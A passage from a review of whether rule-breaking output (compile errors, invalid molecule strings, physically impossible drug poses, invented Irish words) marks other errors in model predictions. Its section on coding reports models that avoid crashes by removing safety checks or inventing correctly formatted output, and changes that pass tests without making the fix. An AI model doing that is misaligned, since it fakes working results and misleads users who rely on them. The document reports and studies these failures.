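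This result does not give a likelihood ratio, because that would also require the pass rate of programs that compiled at the first attempt. Contest problems are hard, so those programs may often fail too. Some programs that did not compile at first may have failed again because the model replaced one compile error with another.

Comparing types of error is more informative. Once the compile error was gone, programs that had lacked an import were about twice as likely to pass as programs that had used an undeclared variable. Nogueira and colleagues attribute the difference to the repair, since adding an import takes one line while fixing an undeclared variable may require changes elsewhere. The difference also fits the idea that a missing import is more often a local mistake, whereas using an undefined name reflects a failure to keep the program consistent. But problem difficulty may account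 for some of the gap. Missing imports made up 39% of compile errors on the easiest problems and 26% on the hardest, while undeclared variables rose from 4% to 8%.

Which mistakes become visible depends on the language's rules. Numeric overflow, where a number is too large for the space set aside for it, caused 44% of the runtime errors in Rust but only about 4% to 5% in C, C++ and Java. Rust checks for overflow in its debugging mode and stops the program, while the other three usually continue with a wrong number. Similarly, Java and Rust tend to stop when input has an unexpected format, whereas the usual C and C++ functions may accept it and store the wrong values. A clean run is therefore weaker evidence of a correct program in C than in Rust.

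### Warnings in programs that run

Static checkers also issue warnings about programs that run normally, and these warnings can be compared with test results without repairing the programs. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Beyond Functional Correctness* for 65,663 Python programs that 73 models wrote to solve contest problems in LiveCodeBench. One of the checkers was Pylint, a widely used tool that sorts its findings by seriousness. Its "error" category is meant for definite coding mistakes that may make a program fail.

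Pylint errors were poor predictors of failed tests. Error counts overlapped strongly between programs that passed and programs that failed, as did counts of less serious warnings. On hard problems, Claude Opus 4's programs averaged 0.40 errors overall but 0.51 among those that passed. For o3, the averages were 0.18 and 0.16. Many of the reported errors must therefore be false alarms or faults that the tests never reach. The Pylint category that best separated passing from failing programs was style, which includes naming and layout.

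Program length complicates the comparison. Correct programs in this collection were longer on average, which gave Pylint more code to check, and some failed programs were short because they were incomplete. When Huang and colleagues counted findings per 100 lines, several differences in the number of findings shrank or reversed. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), a comparison of open coding models, reports an extreme case in which the model with the best score for code structure, Stable-Code-Instruct-3B, was also the worst at solving the problems.

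So a violation that stops a program from running seems to be better evidence of other mistakes than a warning about a program that runs. But the two have not been tested equally fairly, because only the studies of violations that stop a program rely on repairs.

### Code that runs and is wrong

Compile errors are of little use as a warning sign if a model rarely makes them. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, GPT-oss-120B made 102 compile errors in C++, compared with 2,486 for the older and smaller Qwen2.5 14B. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) concludes that larger models are generally correct more often and make fewer errors of certain kinds, but still struggle with deeper reasoning about what code means.

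*Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) reports that models now write nearly perfect syntax but still produce vulnerable programs. Veracode, a security company, tracked more than 100 models for a year. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the share of code that passed Veracode's security tests did not improve.

*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a separate test of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models on 200 coding tasks. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. But only 24% to 36% of the newer models' answers both worked and avoided the security flaw that the task was designed to expose. A compiler would not have helped find these flaws, because most of the programs did what the task asked. Checkmarx,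 which sells security tools, paid for the study but says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

Some users think that silent errors are replacing visible ones. Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds risk models for lenders, made this complaint in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2026. In a passage quoted by the blog birdwatcher (2026), Twiss writes that poor syntax used to be the most common problem, but that newer models such as GPT-5 often avoid a crash by removing safety checks or inventing output in the right format. Twiss also asked several versions of ChatGPT to fix a program that used a column missing from its data table. hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026) says that the older versions tended to point out the missing column or add checks. This was a small test by one user, so it is better evidence that such failures happen than that they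 have become more common.

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) measured silent failures more systematically. Four models, running as coding agents, each made five attempts to fix each of 50 real bugs in Python projects. GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, submitted a patch (a proposed change to the code) in all 250 attempts, but only 44% of its patches passed the project's tests. For 19 bugs, all five patches failed.

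On one measure of similarity, GPT-5's five failed patches for the same bug scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.53 for patches to unrelated bugs. Mehta concludes that the model misread the bug in the same way each time. Anyone who trusted a patch because repeated answers agreed would therefore have been misled. Asking GPT-5 to explain the bug before editing the code raised its success rate only from 44.4% to 46.0%.

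Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, submitted a patch in only 70% of its attempts, but 50% of all its attempts succeeded, so about 71% of the patches it submitted were correct. Its failures were easier to see because many of them produced no patch. Judging the models by whether they produced a patch would have ranked Gemini last, although it fixed more bugs than GPT-5.

Silent mistakes can also spread into later work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of twenty requests from the histories of real projects. Agents that completed most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains. When the starting code had been verified, agents built on it nearly as well as on human code. The problems came from mistakes that an agent did not notice, and agents asked to review code could barely tell correct code from incorrect code.

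Even the tests can miss such mistakes. For *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), two doctoral students inspected model-written changes to open-source projects. Some changes passed every test without making the requested fix, particularly where the original developers had not added a test for it. Pass rates therefore miss some errors both before and after a repair, and if one group of programs contains more of these undetected errors than the other, the measured link will be wrong.

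## Do impossible molecules and structures mark wrong predictions?

Results from repaired programs are uncertain because tests can miss mistakes and a repairer can fix more than the violation. Molecules remove some of this uncertainty, because when a description fits exactly one molecule, a program can compare the repaired answer with the target atom by atom. Researchers can similarly compare predictions of where a drug sits in a protein with the positions measured in laboratories.

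### Molecules written as text

SMILES represents a ring in a line of text by cutting it at one bond and putting the same digit after the two atoms at the cut. For example, `C1CCCCC1` is cyclohexane, a ring of six carbons. Lowercase letters mark atoms in aromatic rings such as benzene, `c1ccccc1`, which chemists draw with alternating single and double bonds.

Both devices create new ways to break the rules. `C1CCCCC` opens a ring and never closes it. `c1cccc1` closes its ring, but each of its five carbons needs exactly one double bond to a neighbour, which is impossible with an odd number of atoms. Tao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on molecule descriptions and sorted invalid strings into six kinds by RDKit's error message. They recorded only the first fault in each string, so a string counted under stray parentheses may also have a carbon with five bonds.

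SELFIES, a notation for molecules from 2020, has no invalid strings. The decoder tracks how many bonds each atom can still form, and if a symbol specifies more than that, it makes fewer. For example, if the last atom of a ring has one bond to spare and the next symbol is `[=C]`, a carbon attached by a double bond, the decoder attaches the carbon by a single bond instead. A string with missing, extra or misordered symbols therefore still produces a molecule, though perhaps not the intended one.

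That guarantee did not make GPT-4 more accurate. With ten worked examples in the prompt, it produced the right molecule for 28.0% of descriptions when it wrote its answers in SMILES, but only 17.9% when it wrote them in SELFIES. Tao and colleagues think one reason is that SMILES is much older and therefore much more common in training data.

### What repaired strings reveal

Tao and colleagues also used SELFIES to repair invalid SMILES. Their program, SmiSelf, reads a faulty string as best it can, skipping unmatched closing parentheses. It converts the result to SELFIES, which trims surplus bonds, and then back to SMILES. One of their examples is `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1=C(=O)O)`, which has a stray parenthesis at the end and a carbon with five bonds in the middle. Dropping the parenthesis and changing the faulty double bond to a single bond gives aspirin.

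SmiSelf does not change valid strings, so the calculation used for the TypeScript programs also works here. It raised GPT-4's share of correct answers from 28.0% to 28.2%. The following table shows the results per 1,000 descriptions.

| | Wrong molecule | Right molecule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid, then repaired | 99 | 2 | 101 |
| Valid at once | 619 | 280 | 899 |
| Total | 718 | 282 | 1,000 |

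About 2% of the repaired strings match the target, compared with 31% of the strings that were valid without repair. The likelihood ratio is about 19, though rounding in the published percentages means it could be anywhere from 13 to 39. Invalidity is far more strongly linked to error here than in any of the TypeScript comparisons. GPT-3.5 shows the same pattern with zero to ten worked examples. At most about 2% of its repaired strings were right, compared with 2% to 16% of its valid ones. However, the check does little as a filter, because discarding GPT-4's invalid strings would raise its accuracy only from 28% to 31%.

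SmiSelf may be responsible for some of the failures. An unmatched closing parenthesis could mean that the model wrote one too many, as in the tetralin example, or that it left out an opening one earlier. Skipping the closing parenthesis gives the right molecule in the first case but the wrong one in the second. Still, if half of the invalid strings had been slips like the tetralin one, and otherwise as good as the valid strings, about 15% of the repaired strings should have matched, but far fewer did.

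Many of the repaired molecules were not close to their targets. A common similarity measure compares the surroundings of each atom in two molecules and gives a score from 0 to 1. GPT-4's valid strings averaged 0.74 against their targets. After repair, the average over all strings was 0.718, so the repaired ones must have averaged about 0.53.

Difficult descriptions may account for part of the gap. In another experiment, Tao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 each of GPT-4's invalid strings and the original description and asked for a correction, repeating the request if the answer was still invalid. This made about 80% of the strings valid, but the share of correct answers stayed at 28.0%, so almost none of the newly valid strings can have been right. Working alone, GPT-3.5 was right on 14% of the full set of descriptions. Either GPT-4 tended to write invalid strings for descriptions that are hard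 for both models, or seeing the invalid string made GPT-3.5 less accurate.

The link is much less regular when the task has many right answers. Tao and colleagues tested three chemical classes used in making plastics. They gave GPT-3.5 a few members of each class and had it write 100 more, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that included SMILES grammar rules. The table leaves out cases with fewer than ten invalid strings.

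| Class and prompt | Valid strings in the class | Repaired strings in the class | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrylates, ordinary prompt | 19 of 23 (83%) | 64 of 77 (83%) | 1.0 |
| Isocyanates, grammar prompt | 65 of 71 (92%) | 14 of 29 (48%) | 4.0 |
| Chain extenders, grammar prompt | 84 of 86 (98%) | 12 of 14 (86%) | 4.0 |

More than three quarters of the acrylate strings were invalid, but the repaired ones belonged to the class exactly as often as the valid ones. A model that breaks a rule this often probably does so habitually, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did when it left out imports. The last row is based on only four wrong molecules, so it means little by itself. Class membership is also a lenient standard, because any molecule that contains the right group of atoms counts as an acrylate, regardless of the rest of its structure.

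### Should invalid strings be thrown away or repaired?

Chemists searching for new drug candidates aren't looking for one particular molecule, and they disagree about whether invalid strings are useful. In 2024 Michael Skinnider argued that invalid strings are mostly samples to which the model assigned low probability. If so, discarding them would improve the remaining samples, and a notation that cannot produce them, such as SELFIES, would lose a useful filter. Later papers mostly cite his comparison of SELFIES with SMILES. *ChemFixer* (Park, Song and Lee, 2025) reports his finding that SELFIES biases the range of molecules a model learns and makes it generalise less well.

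Park and colleagues take the opposite view and treat invalid strings as candidate molecules lost to writing errors. To train a repair program, they had a generator reproduce known molecules, collected its invalid attempts, and taught the program to turn each one into the molecule the generator was supposed to write. They then applied the program to invalid strings from six generators and made between 46% and 72% of them valid.

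Park and colleagues also tested whether the repaired molecules look like ordinary drug-like ones. For each generator, they compared 5,000 of its molecules and 5,000 repaired ones with a set of real molecules, using a measure of distance based on chemical and biological properties. In all six cases, the repaired molecules were 5% to 12% further from the real ones than the generator's own molecules were. Park and colleagues read this as a sign that repair preserves what the generators had learned, and the differences are small. But all six differences are in the direction Skinnider's argument would predict, and the comparison leaves out the strings that the program could not repair, which might be the worst.

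A repaired molecule may also differ from the intended one. In one case, the original drug had a two-carbon chain attached to a sulfur atom, and the repaired version had a second sulfur in place of one of the carbons. This would be an error to someone who wanted the original drug, but Park and colleagues present it as a new candidate that is predicted to bind some of the same proteins.

The two sides can both be right, because invalid strings may be worse than average and still include molecules worth keeping. Repair can add more when a generator produces more invalid strings. The six generators produced between 93% and 99% valid strings, so a user who discarded the rest would lose little. Repair could add more for a model trained on only about 2,100 drugs, where it raised validity by more than 30%.

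If Skinnider's explanation is right, violations and other errors should also both become more common as a model moves to less likely answers. Retrosynthesis, the task of working out which starting materials could make a given product, would be a good test of this because a model can give a ranked list of suggestions. A second model can then predict what each set of materials would produce, and a suggestion passes this round trip if the prediction matches the original product.

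An invalid suggestion cannot pass, so a fair test would count only the valid ones. If Skinnider is right, valid suggestions should pass less often further down the list, where invalid ones should also be more common. Low probability would then cause both the invalid suggestions and the failures among valid ones, but a user who can see the ranking would not need to check validity to get that warning.

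### Checking where a drug sits in a protein

Many drugs are small molecules that work by fitting into a pocket in a protein, and chemists want to know exactly how they fit. The small molecule is called the *ligand*, and its predicted position and shape are called a *pose*. Docking programs place the ligand in a known protein structure. Co-folding models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predict the structures of the protein and ligand together, from the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical formula.

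Researchers grade a pose by comparing it with a structure measured by X-ray crystallography. They square the distance between each ligand atom's predicted and measured positions, average the squares and take the square root. A pose usually counts as accurate if this root-mean-square deviation is below 2 ångström, a little more than the length of a carbon-carbon bond. Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, call this threshold arbitrary but widely used.

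Their PoseBusters checks instead test whether a pose is physically possible. A *steric clash* occurs when two unbonded atoms are so close that they would overlap. PoseBusters reports a clash if a ligand atom and a protein atom are closer than 75% of the sum of their radii. It also rejects a pose if more than 7.5% of the ligand's volume lies inside the protein, using somewhat smaller atoms for this calculation to allow for close contacts.

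*Chirality* is the handedness of a molecule. Four different groups bonded to a carbon atom can sit in two arrangements that mirror each other, like left and right hands. A pose with the wrong arrangement shows a different substance, which may not fit the pocket. PoseBusters detects this error by comparing the pose with the ligand the user specified. The check doesn't require the correct pose, because the user already knows the molecule and wants to know only where it goes.

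The remaining checks cover bond lengths, angles, ring flatness and strain. A pose fails the strain check if its energy is more than 100 times the average energy of 50 relaxed shapes of the same molecule. Buttenschoen and colleagues set these limits so that nearly all the measured structures in their two test sets pass. Stricter limits would cause many false alarms, since an earlier study found clashes in 81 of 305 high-quality measured structures.

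### Accurate poses that fail the checks

Buttenschoen and colleagues tested two traditional programs and five machine-learning programs, the latter all from 2021 to 2023 and long since surpassed. Many poses were accurate but physically impossible. For example, a DiffDock pose only 1.6 ångström from the measured one overlapped the protein, and a Uni-Mol pose at 1.4 ångström had badly distorted bond angles.

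Calculating a likelihood ratio requires all four cells of the table from the earlier example, and the published percentages fill only two. They give the share of accurate poses that fail a check (the false-alarm rate) but not the share of inaccurate poses that do. That second share can be at most 100%, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the false-alarm rate. These are the results on a standard set of 85 structures.

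| Program | Accurate poses | Accurate and valid | False-alarm rate | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (traditional) | 67% | 64% | 5% | 19 |
| DiffDock | 72% | 47% | 34% | 2.9 |
| Uni-Mol | 45% | 12% | 74% | 1.4 |
| TankBind | 59% | 6% | 90% | 1.1 |

For TankBind and Uni-Mol, a violation was almost useless as a warning, because nearly every pose had one. TankBind often ignored handedness and Uni-Mol systematically got bond lengths wrong, whether or not they had placed the ligand correctly. For DiffDock, a violation could have been a moderate warning at best. The limit for Gold is too high to show whether a violation was a useful warning.

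Newer models allow a rough estimate of the ratio itself. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, analysed 13,396 sets of predictions by seven co-folding models, including AlphaFold 3. Each set contains 25 poses of one ligand by one model. In 6.2% of the sets, no pose passed the PoseBusters checks. Among sets in which all 25 poses were accurate, that share averaged 5.5% across the models.

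About 45% of all sets were entirely accurate, based on their other figures. About 6.8% of the remaining sets must therefore have had no valid pose, which gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. The two published percentages weight the models slightly differently, so the last digit is uncertain. Used as a warning, the lack of a valid pose would have an AUROC of about 0.51.

This measures an extreme case, in which all 25 poses fail. Some ligands may fail the checks whatever the model does. For example, PoseBusters can flag ligands held close to a metal ion even in accurate structures. A failure repeated 25 times could therefore reflect the ligand and the checks more than the model, and the ratio for a single violation, among poses of the same ligand, could be higher.

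### Removing violations without moving the ligand

*Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues, October 2026) removed violations during generation and measured the effect on accuracy. The experiment used Boltz-2 and OpenFold-3, two open models with the same basic design as AlphaFold 3. These models start with atoms in random positions and refine the structure over 200 steps. At each step, a neural network estimates the finished structure, and the software moves the atoms part of the way towards it. The software also adds fresh noise at every step up to about the 154th, and the remaining steps move the structure by less than 0.1 ångström.

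The researchers added a correction, called a projection, to the last 40 steps. It finds atoms that are too close together in different chains (proteins, strands of DNA or RNA, or ligands). It then pushes the atoms slightly apart in up to 200 of the worst overlaps, moving no atom by more than 0.45 ångström in a step for Boltz-2. A second routine adjusts the ligand's bonds, angles, flat rings and handedness, and neither routine changes the neural network.

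The corrections removed every violation the researchers tested for and barely changed accuracy. The first three rows below come from structures that Buttenschoen and colleagues had collected, split into those with one protein chain and those with several.

| Structures | Model | Valid before | Valid after | Ligands within 2 Å before | Ligands within 2 Å after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several chains | Boltz-2 | 50.0% | 100% | 62.1% | 62.1% |
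| Several chains | OpenFold-3 | 58.5% | 100% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| One chain | OpenFold-3 | 85.8% | 100% | 81.7% | 81.0% |
| Boltz test set | Boltz-2 | 60.8% | 100% | 61.9% | 61.9% |

Each figure is for the best of five samples, chosen separately for validity and accuracy. The checks are the Boltz developers' own, which overlap with PoseBusters but leave out some tests, such as strain. The correction targets the same rules that the checks enforce, so a score of 100% means only that these particular faults are gone.

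Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues conclude that most violations are "small residual violations" left after the model has put the parts roughly where they belong. If so, a clash would be a poor sign of larger errors. The results fit this reading, but the unchanged accuracy does not prove it. Even if every structure with a clash also had a misplaced ligand, pushing a few atoms apart would remove the clash but leave the ligand in the wrong place, so accuracy would still not change.

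The totals rule out a very strong link between invalid structures and inaccurate poses. For Boltz-2, half of the structures with several chains had no valid sample, while about 38% of ligands had no accurate pose. Even if all 38% fell within the invalid half, about 12% of the total would have an accurate pose but no valid sample. The false-alarm rate is therefore at least 19%, and the likelihood ratio is at most about 5. The limit for OpenFold-3 is also about 5. For both models, the actual ratio could be well below that, or there could be no link at all.

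The location of the violations is better evidence for the researchers' view. In the structures with several chains, Boltz-2's remaining faults were 139 pairs of clashing chains and four clashes inside ligands. Two proteins can clash far from the pocket, with no obvious reason for that to affect the ligand. More chains also give more opportunities for a clash, just as longer text gives more opportunities to break a rule. Boltz-2 produced a valid sample for 95% of structures with one protein chain and 50% of those with several, while the share of accurate ligands fell only from 69% to 62%.

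These clashes are local, but they come from what the model has learned and not from chance in the sampling. On the four targets that needed the most correction, the network's next estimate restored about 92% of the overlap that each correction had removed. Even so, over the 40 steps of repeated correction, the overlap in the network's own estimates fell by 80%, while without corrections it rose by 12%.

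Repairing a finished structure works less well. When the researchers applied the same clean-up once, after the last step, only 22% of a set of difficult targets became valid. Repeating the clean-up raised that share to 90% but slightly lowered a general measure of structural accuracy, from 0.81 to 0.79.

### Clashes and wrong handedness

Violations differ in how they respond to repair. *PoseX* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 programs on newly measured structures, with and without *relaxation*, which shifts atoms until the forces between them are low. Relaxation removed most clashes, in which an atom is too close to the protein. Before relaxation, SurfDock had the most accurate poses of all the programs, but nearly half of them contained a clash. Afterwards, 78% of its poses on the main test were both accurate and valid, more than for any other program. Most of SurfDock's clashes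 must have been small faults in good predictions.

Relaxation could not correct handedness. Turning a left-handed arrangement into a right-handed one means moving groups of atoms past each other, and relaxation moves atoms only slightly. As a result, it did little to improve the predictions of AlphaFold 3 and similar models, or those of Uni-Mol Docking V2, whose failures were largely handedness errors.

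Wrong handedness may also come from unfamiliar input. Jiang and colleagues cite work on AlphaFold 3's trouble with D-peptides, mirror images of the chains that make up natural proteins. The model trained almost entirely on the natural form. Wrong handedness would then be a sign of input that also tends to produce misplaced ligands. When Jiang and colleagues docked ligands into pockets unlike any in earlier structures, the average error of Chai-1, another co-folding model, rose from 2.4 to 5.7 ångström.

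This makes a handedness error a more promising warning sign than a clash, but the evidence is indirect. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues corrected OpenFold-3's handedness errors during generation, and accuracy barely changed. OpenFold-3 also made more handedness errors than Boltz-2 on single-chain structures, yet placed more ligands correctly. Nobody has yet shown that a given model's wrong-handed poses are misplaced more often than its other poses.

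### Confidence scores and clean mistakes

AlphaFold 3 already treats clashes as a warning. It produces several samples and ranks them by a confidence score that includes a large penalty for clashes between chains. The penalty lowers a sample's rank but doesn't correct its structure, so it can help only if another sample is free of clashes. For 26% of 66 targets from CASP15, a 2022 prediction contest, Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues found no valid structure among AlphaFold 3's five samples.

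Ranking poses by confidence improves accuracy only slightly, even when there are several to choose from. Broster and colleagues compared the top-ranked pose in each set of 25 with one picked at random. Averaged over seven models, the pose with the highest overall confidence was accurate 60.0% of the time, and the random pose 58.6%. A major reason is that in about three quarters of the sets, the poses were either all accurate or all inaccurate, so no ranking could have changed the result.

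Boltz-2x intervenes more forcefully by running Boltz-2 with several candidates at once, steering them towards physically possible shapes and keeping the better ones. On the benchmarks, all its best-of-five structures were valid, and its average accuracy was close to that of ordinary Boltz-2. But Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues describe two targets on which it was much less accurate. On 7p5t, the best ordinary sample was 1.4 ångström from the measured pose and the best steered one was 11.2 ångström away. All five steered samples put the tail of the ligand outside the channel where it belongs. On the other target, the error rose from 0.3 to 3.7 ångström. The gentler projection left both predictions as accurate as before.

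A user who looked only at the validity checks would have preferred the steered structures. The steered poses also varied much less than the ordinary ones, so the user would have seen five similar predictions that passed the checks but were all wrong.

### Agreement among 25 samples

Such cases seem to be exceptions. In a result from November 2026, Broster and colleagues found that agreement among a model's poses is a good guide to whether they are right. Their score, CORE, takes each of the 25 poses and measures its distance to the three most similar ones. It treats any distance above 2 ångström as 2, divides by 2, averages the results and subtracts the average from 1:

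CORE = 1 − average of min(*d*, 2 Å) / 2 Å

The score is 0.9 if every pose has three others at a distance of 0.2 ångström, and 0 if no pose has another within 2 ångström. Calculating the score requires neither the measured structure nor further training.

Broster and colleagues used the CORE score to predict whether the top-ranked pose was correct, after discarding poses that failed the PoseBusters checks. Its AUROC, averaged over the seven models, was 0.866, compared with 0.757 for the models' own confidence in the contact between protein and ligand and 0.714 for their overall confidence. In the tenth of sets with the highest CORE scores, 96% of top-ranked poses were correct, compared with 6% in the lowest tenth. The exact formula matters little, since the average distance between all pairs of poses had an AUROC of 0.848.

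Agreement also did better than a comparison with known structures. One measure of how closely a target resembles the training data had an AUROC of 0.771, even though calculating it requires the measured pose, which a user would not have. When a set had high agreement but little resemblance to the training data, 82% of top-ranked poses were correct, compared with only 31% when agreement was low and resemblance was high.

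Part of this success follows from the definitions. If all 25 poses are close to the measured one, they must be close to each other. Inaccurate poses can either scatter or share the same error, and in these models they mostly scatter. The average distance between poses was 0.3 ångströms in sets where every pose was accurate and 3.1 ångströms in sets where none was. Steering could weaken the signal by drawing the samples together, as on 7p5t.

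Broster and colleagues use the PoseBusters checks to choose which pose to keep, but they calculate CORE from all 25 poses, because an impossible pose still shows where the model tends to put the ligand. If ten poses have distorted rings but sit in the same part of the pocket as the other fifteen, they still count towards agreement. CORE scores the set as a whole, so a chemist cannot use it to pick the best of the 25 poses.

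Disagreement may not always mean an error, either. A crystal structure records a single arrangement, but Broster and colleagues point out that a real ligand may move between several. A future model that reproduced this movement correctly would produce varied poses and receive a low score.

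## Do impossible words mark unreliable text?

A program can compare a molecule with its target atom by atom, but a passage usually has many correct translations, and judging one takes a person who knows both languages. A warning sign that is easy to check would therefore be especially useful for text. One candidate is a word that breaks the sound rules of its language.

*Phonotactic Complexity and its Trade-offs* (2020) defines *phonotactics* as the study of which sequences of sounds make natural-sounding words. Linguists also use the term for the rules themselves. For example, English words can begin with *gl* but not *ml*, although both *m* and *l* are common.

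A wrong word can be illegal, legal but nonexistent, or real but misused. In *Synthetic Fluency*, Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2025) report all three in Irish translations by two OpenAI models. One model translated "evolution" as *evoláid*, which they count as illegal because the Irish alphabet has no *v*. It translated "windmill" as *gaothmhoill*, which correctly joins the words for "wind" and "delay" but does not exist. It also translated the "execution" of computer code as *comhoibriú*, a real word that means "cooperation". A phonotactic check could catch only *evoláid*. A dictionary would also catch *gaothmhoill*, but recognizing that *comhoibriú* is wrong requires understanding the sentence.

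### Two ways to check a word

The Hawaiian rule (C)V(V) is a *syllable template*. It rejects *malok* but accepts *malo*, "loincloth", which divides into *ma* and *lo*.

The other kind of check uses a list of real words instead of a written rule. It estimates from the list how likely each sound is to follow the one before it, then multiplies these probabilities. Hawaiian spelling has roughly one letter per sound, so we can use letters in place of sounds. Suppose the list contains only *aloha, mahalo, kai, wai, lani, moana, hale, pali, nalu* and *moku*.

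| Step | How often it happens in the list |
|---|---|
| A word starts with *m* | 3 of 10 |
| *a* follows *m* | 1 of 3 |
| *l* follows *a* | 5 of 12 |
| *o* follows *l* | 2 of 6 |
| The word ends after *o* | 1 of 4 |
| *k* follows *o* | 1 of 4 |
| The word ends after *k* | 0 of 2 |

*malo*: 3/10 × 1/3 × 5/12 × 2/6 × 1/4 ≈ 0.0035

*malok*: 3/10 × 1/3 × 5/12 × 2/6 × 1/4 × 0/2 = 0

*Malo* passes even though it isn't on the list, because every step in it occurs in some listed word. With a short list, a count of zero may only mean that a legal pair is rare, so programs usually add a small amount to every count. They also adjust for length, because long words have more probabilities to multiply.

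In English, the line between legal and illegal words is less sharp. In *Stochastic phonological grammars and acceptability*, six people listened to invented words and judged whether each could be English. Some of the words came in pairs that differed only in their opening cluster, such as *gl* in one and *ml* in the other. The listeners accepted some words containing a part that never occurs in English. Three of the four probability scores tested correlated significantly with their judgments.

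### Irish words that do not exist

Castilho and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, both now old, to translate two technology articles and a talk on synthetic life from English into Irish. The texts had 225 sentences and about 24,000 tokens. The researchers chose technical texts because general news had produced no invented words in a pilot test, so their rates of invented words are higher than an ordinary user would find. If a model left a word in English, they told it to translate the text again, including that word, which may have encouraged it to invent one.

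GPT-4o invented 21 words, or 0.86 per 1,000 tokens, and Mini invented 52, or 2.14 per 1,000. Ten of the 73 were verbs, such as *tendeann* for "tends", formed by adding an Irish ending to the English verb. The other 63 were nouns, which the researchers sorted into six types.

| Type | Example | How the model formed it |
|---|---|---|
| Compound | *gaothmhoill*, "windmill" | Joined two Irish nouns |
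| "Lazy Gaelicisation" | *blaide*, "blades" | Respelled the English word, although Irish has *lanna* |
| "Good" invention | *fótamhicreagraf*, "photomicrograph" | Built a plausible term where Irish has no official one |
| Code-switching | *fanaithe*, "fans" | Put an Irish plural ending on an English noun |
| Prefix | *tríphéirí*, "triplets" | Put the right prefix on the wrong noun |
| Suffix | *ghéineomaí*, "genome" | Added an ending common in names of occupations |

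The researchers judged that 15 of GPT-4o's 21 invented words (71%) followed Irish spelling and word-formation rules, compared with 21 of Mini's 52 (40%). GPT-4o produced about two fifths as many invented words as Mini, but only about a fifth as many ill-formed ones (6 against 31). Counting only the ill-formed words would therefore overstate how much better GPT-4o was.

A phonotactic check would miss all 36 well-formed inventions, because only a dictionary can show that a well-formed word does not exist. It would probably also miss many of the other 37, because word-formation rules cover more than sound sequences. In *athsraitheadh*, for example, GPT-4o failed to soften the *s* after the prefix *ath-*, but Irish allows both sounds.

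Language models are good at applying word-formation rules to unfamiliar words, so it is not surprising that they invent well-formed words. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) found that models applied these rules to unfamiliar words about as accurately as people overall. The ability to form the correct plural of a new noun also lets a model form a plausible noun that nobody uses.

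Models may invent labels more often when training data are scarce. *CWoMP* (2026) examined GlossLM, a model that labels the parts of words with their meanings and grammatical roles, and counted labels as illegal if they never appeared in the training vocabulary. The rate of illegal labels was 0.42% for Nyangbo, a language of Ghana, and between 1% and 7% for five other languages. For Gitksan, a Canadian language with very few training sentences, it was 45%. This fits the shared-cause explanation, because a model with so little data probably makes many other mistakes.

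### Names, loanwords and old spelling

Irish has legitimate loanwords that break a simple rule, as Hawaiian does with *Kristo*. Castilho and colleagues treat *v* as foreign to Irish, but the word they give as the correct Irish for "kilowatt", *cileavata*, contains one. Loanwords like this are common in technical writing, where the models also invented the most words. Dialects cause a similar problem, because Hawaiian speakers on Niʻihau often use *t* where the standard language has *k*, and a checker that knew only the eight standard consonants would reject those words.

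Dictionaries also have gaps. *How to do lexical quality estimation* (2016) tested modern Finnish word-analysis software on carefully edited text, mainly from the nineteenth century. The software did not recognise 30% to 40% of the distinct words and at least 14% of the running text. An Irish dictionary would flag *fótamhicreagraf*, which may be a good translation.

Because invented words are rare, false alarms can outnumber real warnings even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose, optimistically, that a phonotactic check caught all 31 of Mini's ill-formed words and wrongly rejected one token in 200. It would raise about 120 false alarms, and only a fifth of its warnings would be real. For GPT-4o, about one warning in 20 would be real. Ignoring capitalised words would avoid many of the false alarms from names, but the check would then miss names the model had invented.

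### Non-words in transcripts

Libraries already use unknown words to judge the quality of whole texts. They have scanned far more pages than anyone can check by hand, and the software that converts the scans to text does so with uneven accuracy. *Automatic quality evaluation and (semi-) automatic improvement of OCR models* (2016) estimated accuracy partly from how word-like the output was. *Rerunning OCR* (2021) describes a check that combines a dictionary, three-letter sequences, a search for garbage strings and the year of publication.

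In *Evaluation of HTR models without Ground Truth Material* (2022), Ströbel, Clematide and colleagues tested several such measures on sixteenth-century handwriting, mostly from the correspondence of the Swiss reformer Heinrich Bullinger. They ran dozens of handwriting-recognition models on three sets of lines. For each model, they compared the share of wrong characters with the share of output words that occurred in a large collection of Latin text. The share of known words explained 92% to 99% of the variation in error rates.

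The share of known letter pairs, which is closer to a phonotactic check, explained 42% on one set, 14% on another and nothing on the third. Sequences of seven letters did as well as whole words. Pairs probably did badly because the check only tested whether a pair occurred anywhere in a collection of about 200 million words, and almost every pair does. A score based on probabilities might do better.

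These impressive figures are weak evidence about residual errors. A misread letter often turns a real word into a non-word, so the measure partly counts the errors it is supposed to predict. The figures also compare models with each other, so they do not show that the words around a non-word are less reliable.

There seems to be no comparable test for speech recognition. Traditional speech recognisers choose from a fixed list of words, so all their mistakes are real words, and checking words against a dictionary cannot catch them.

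### Transcribers that correct the page

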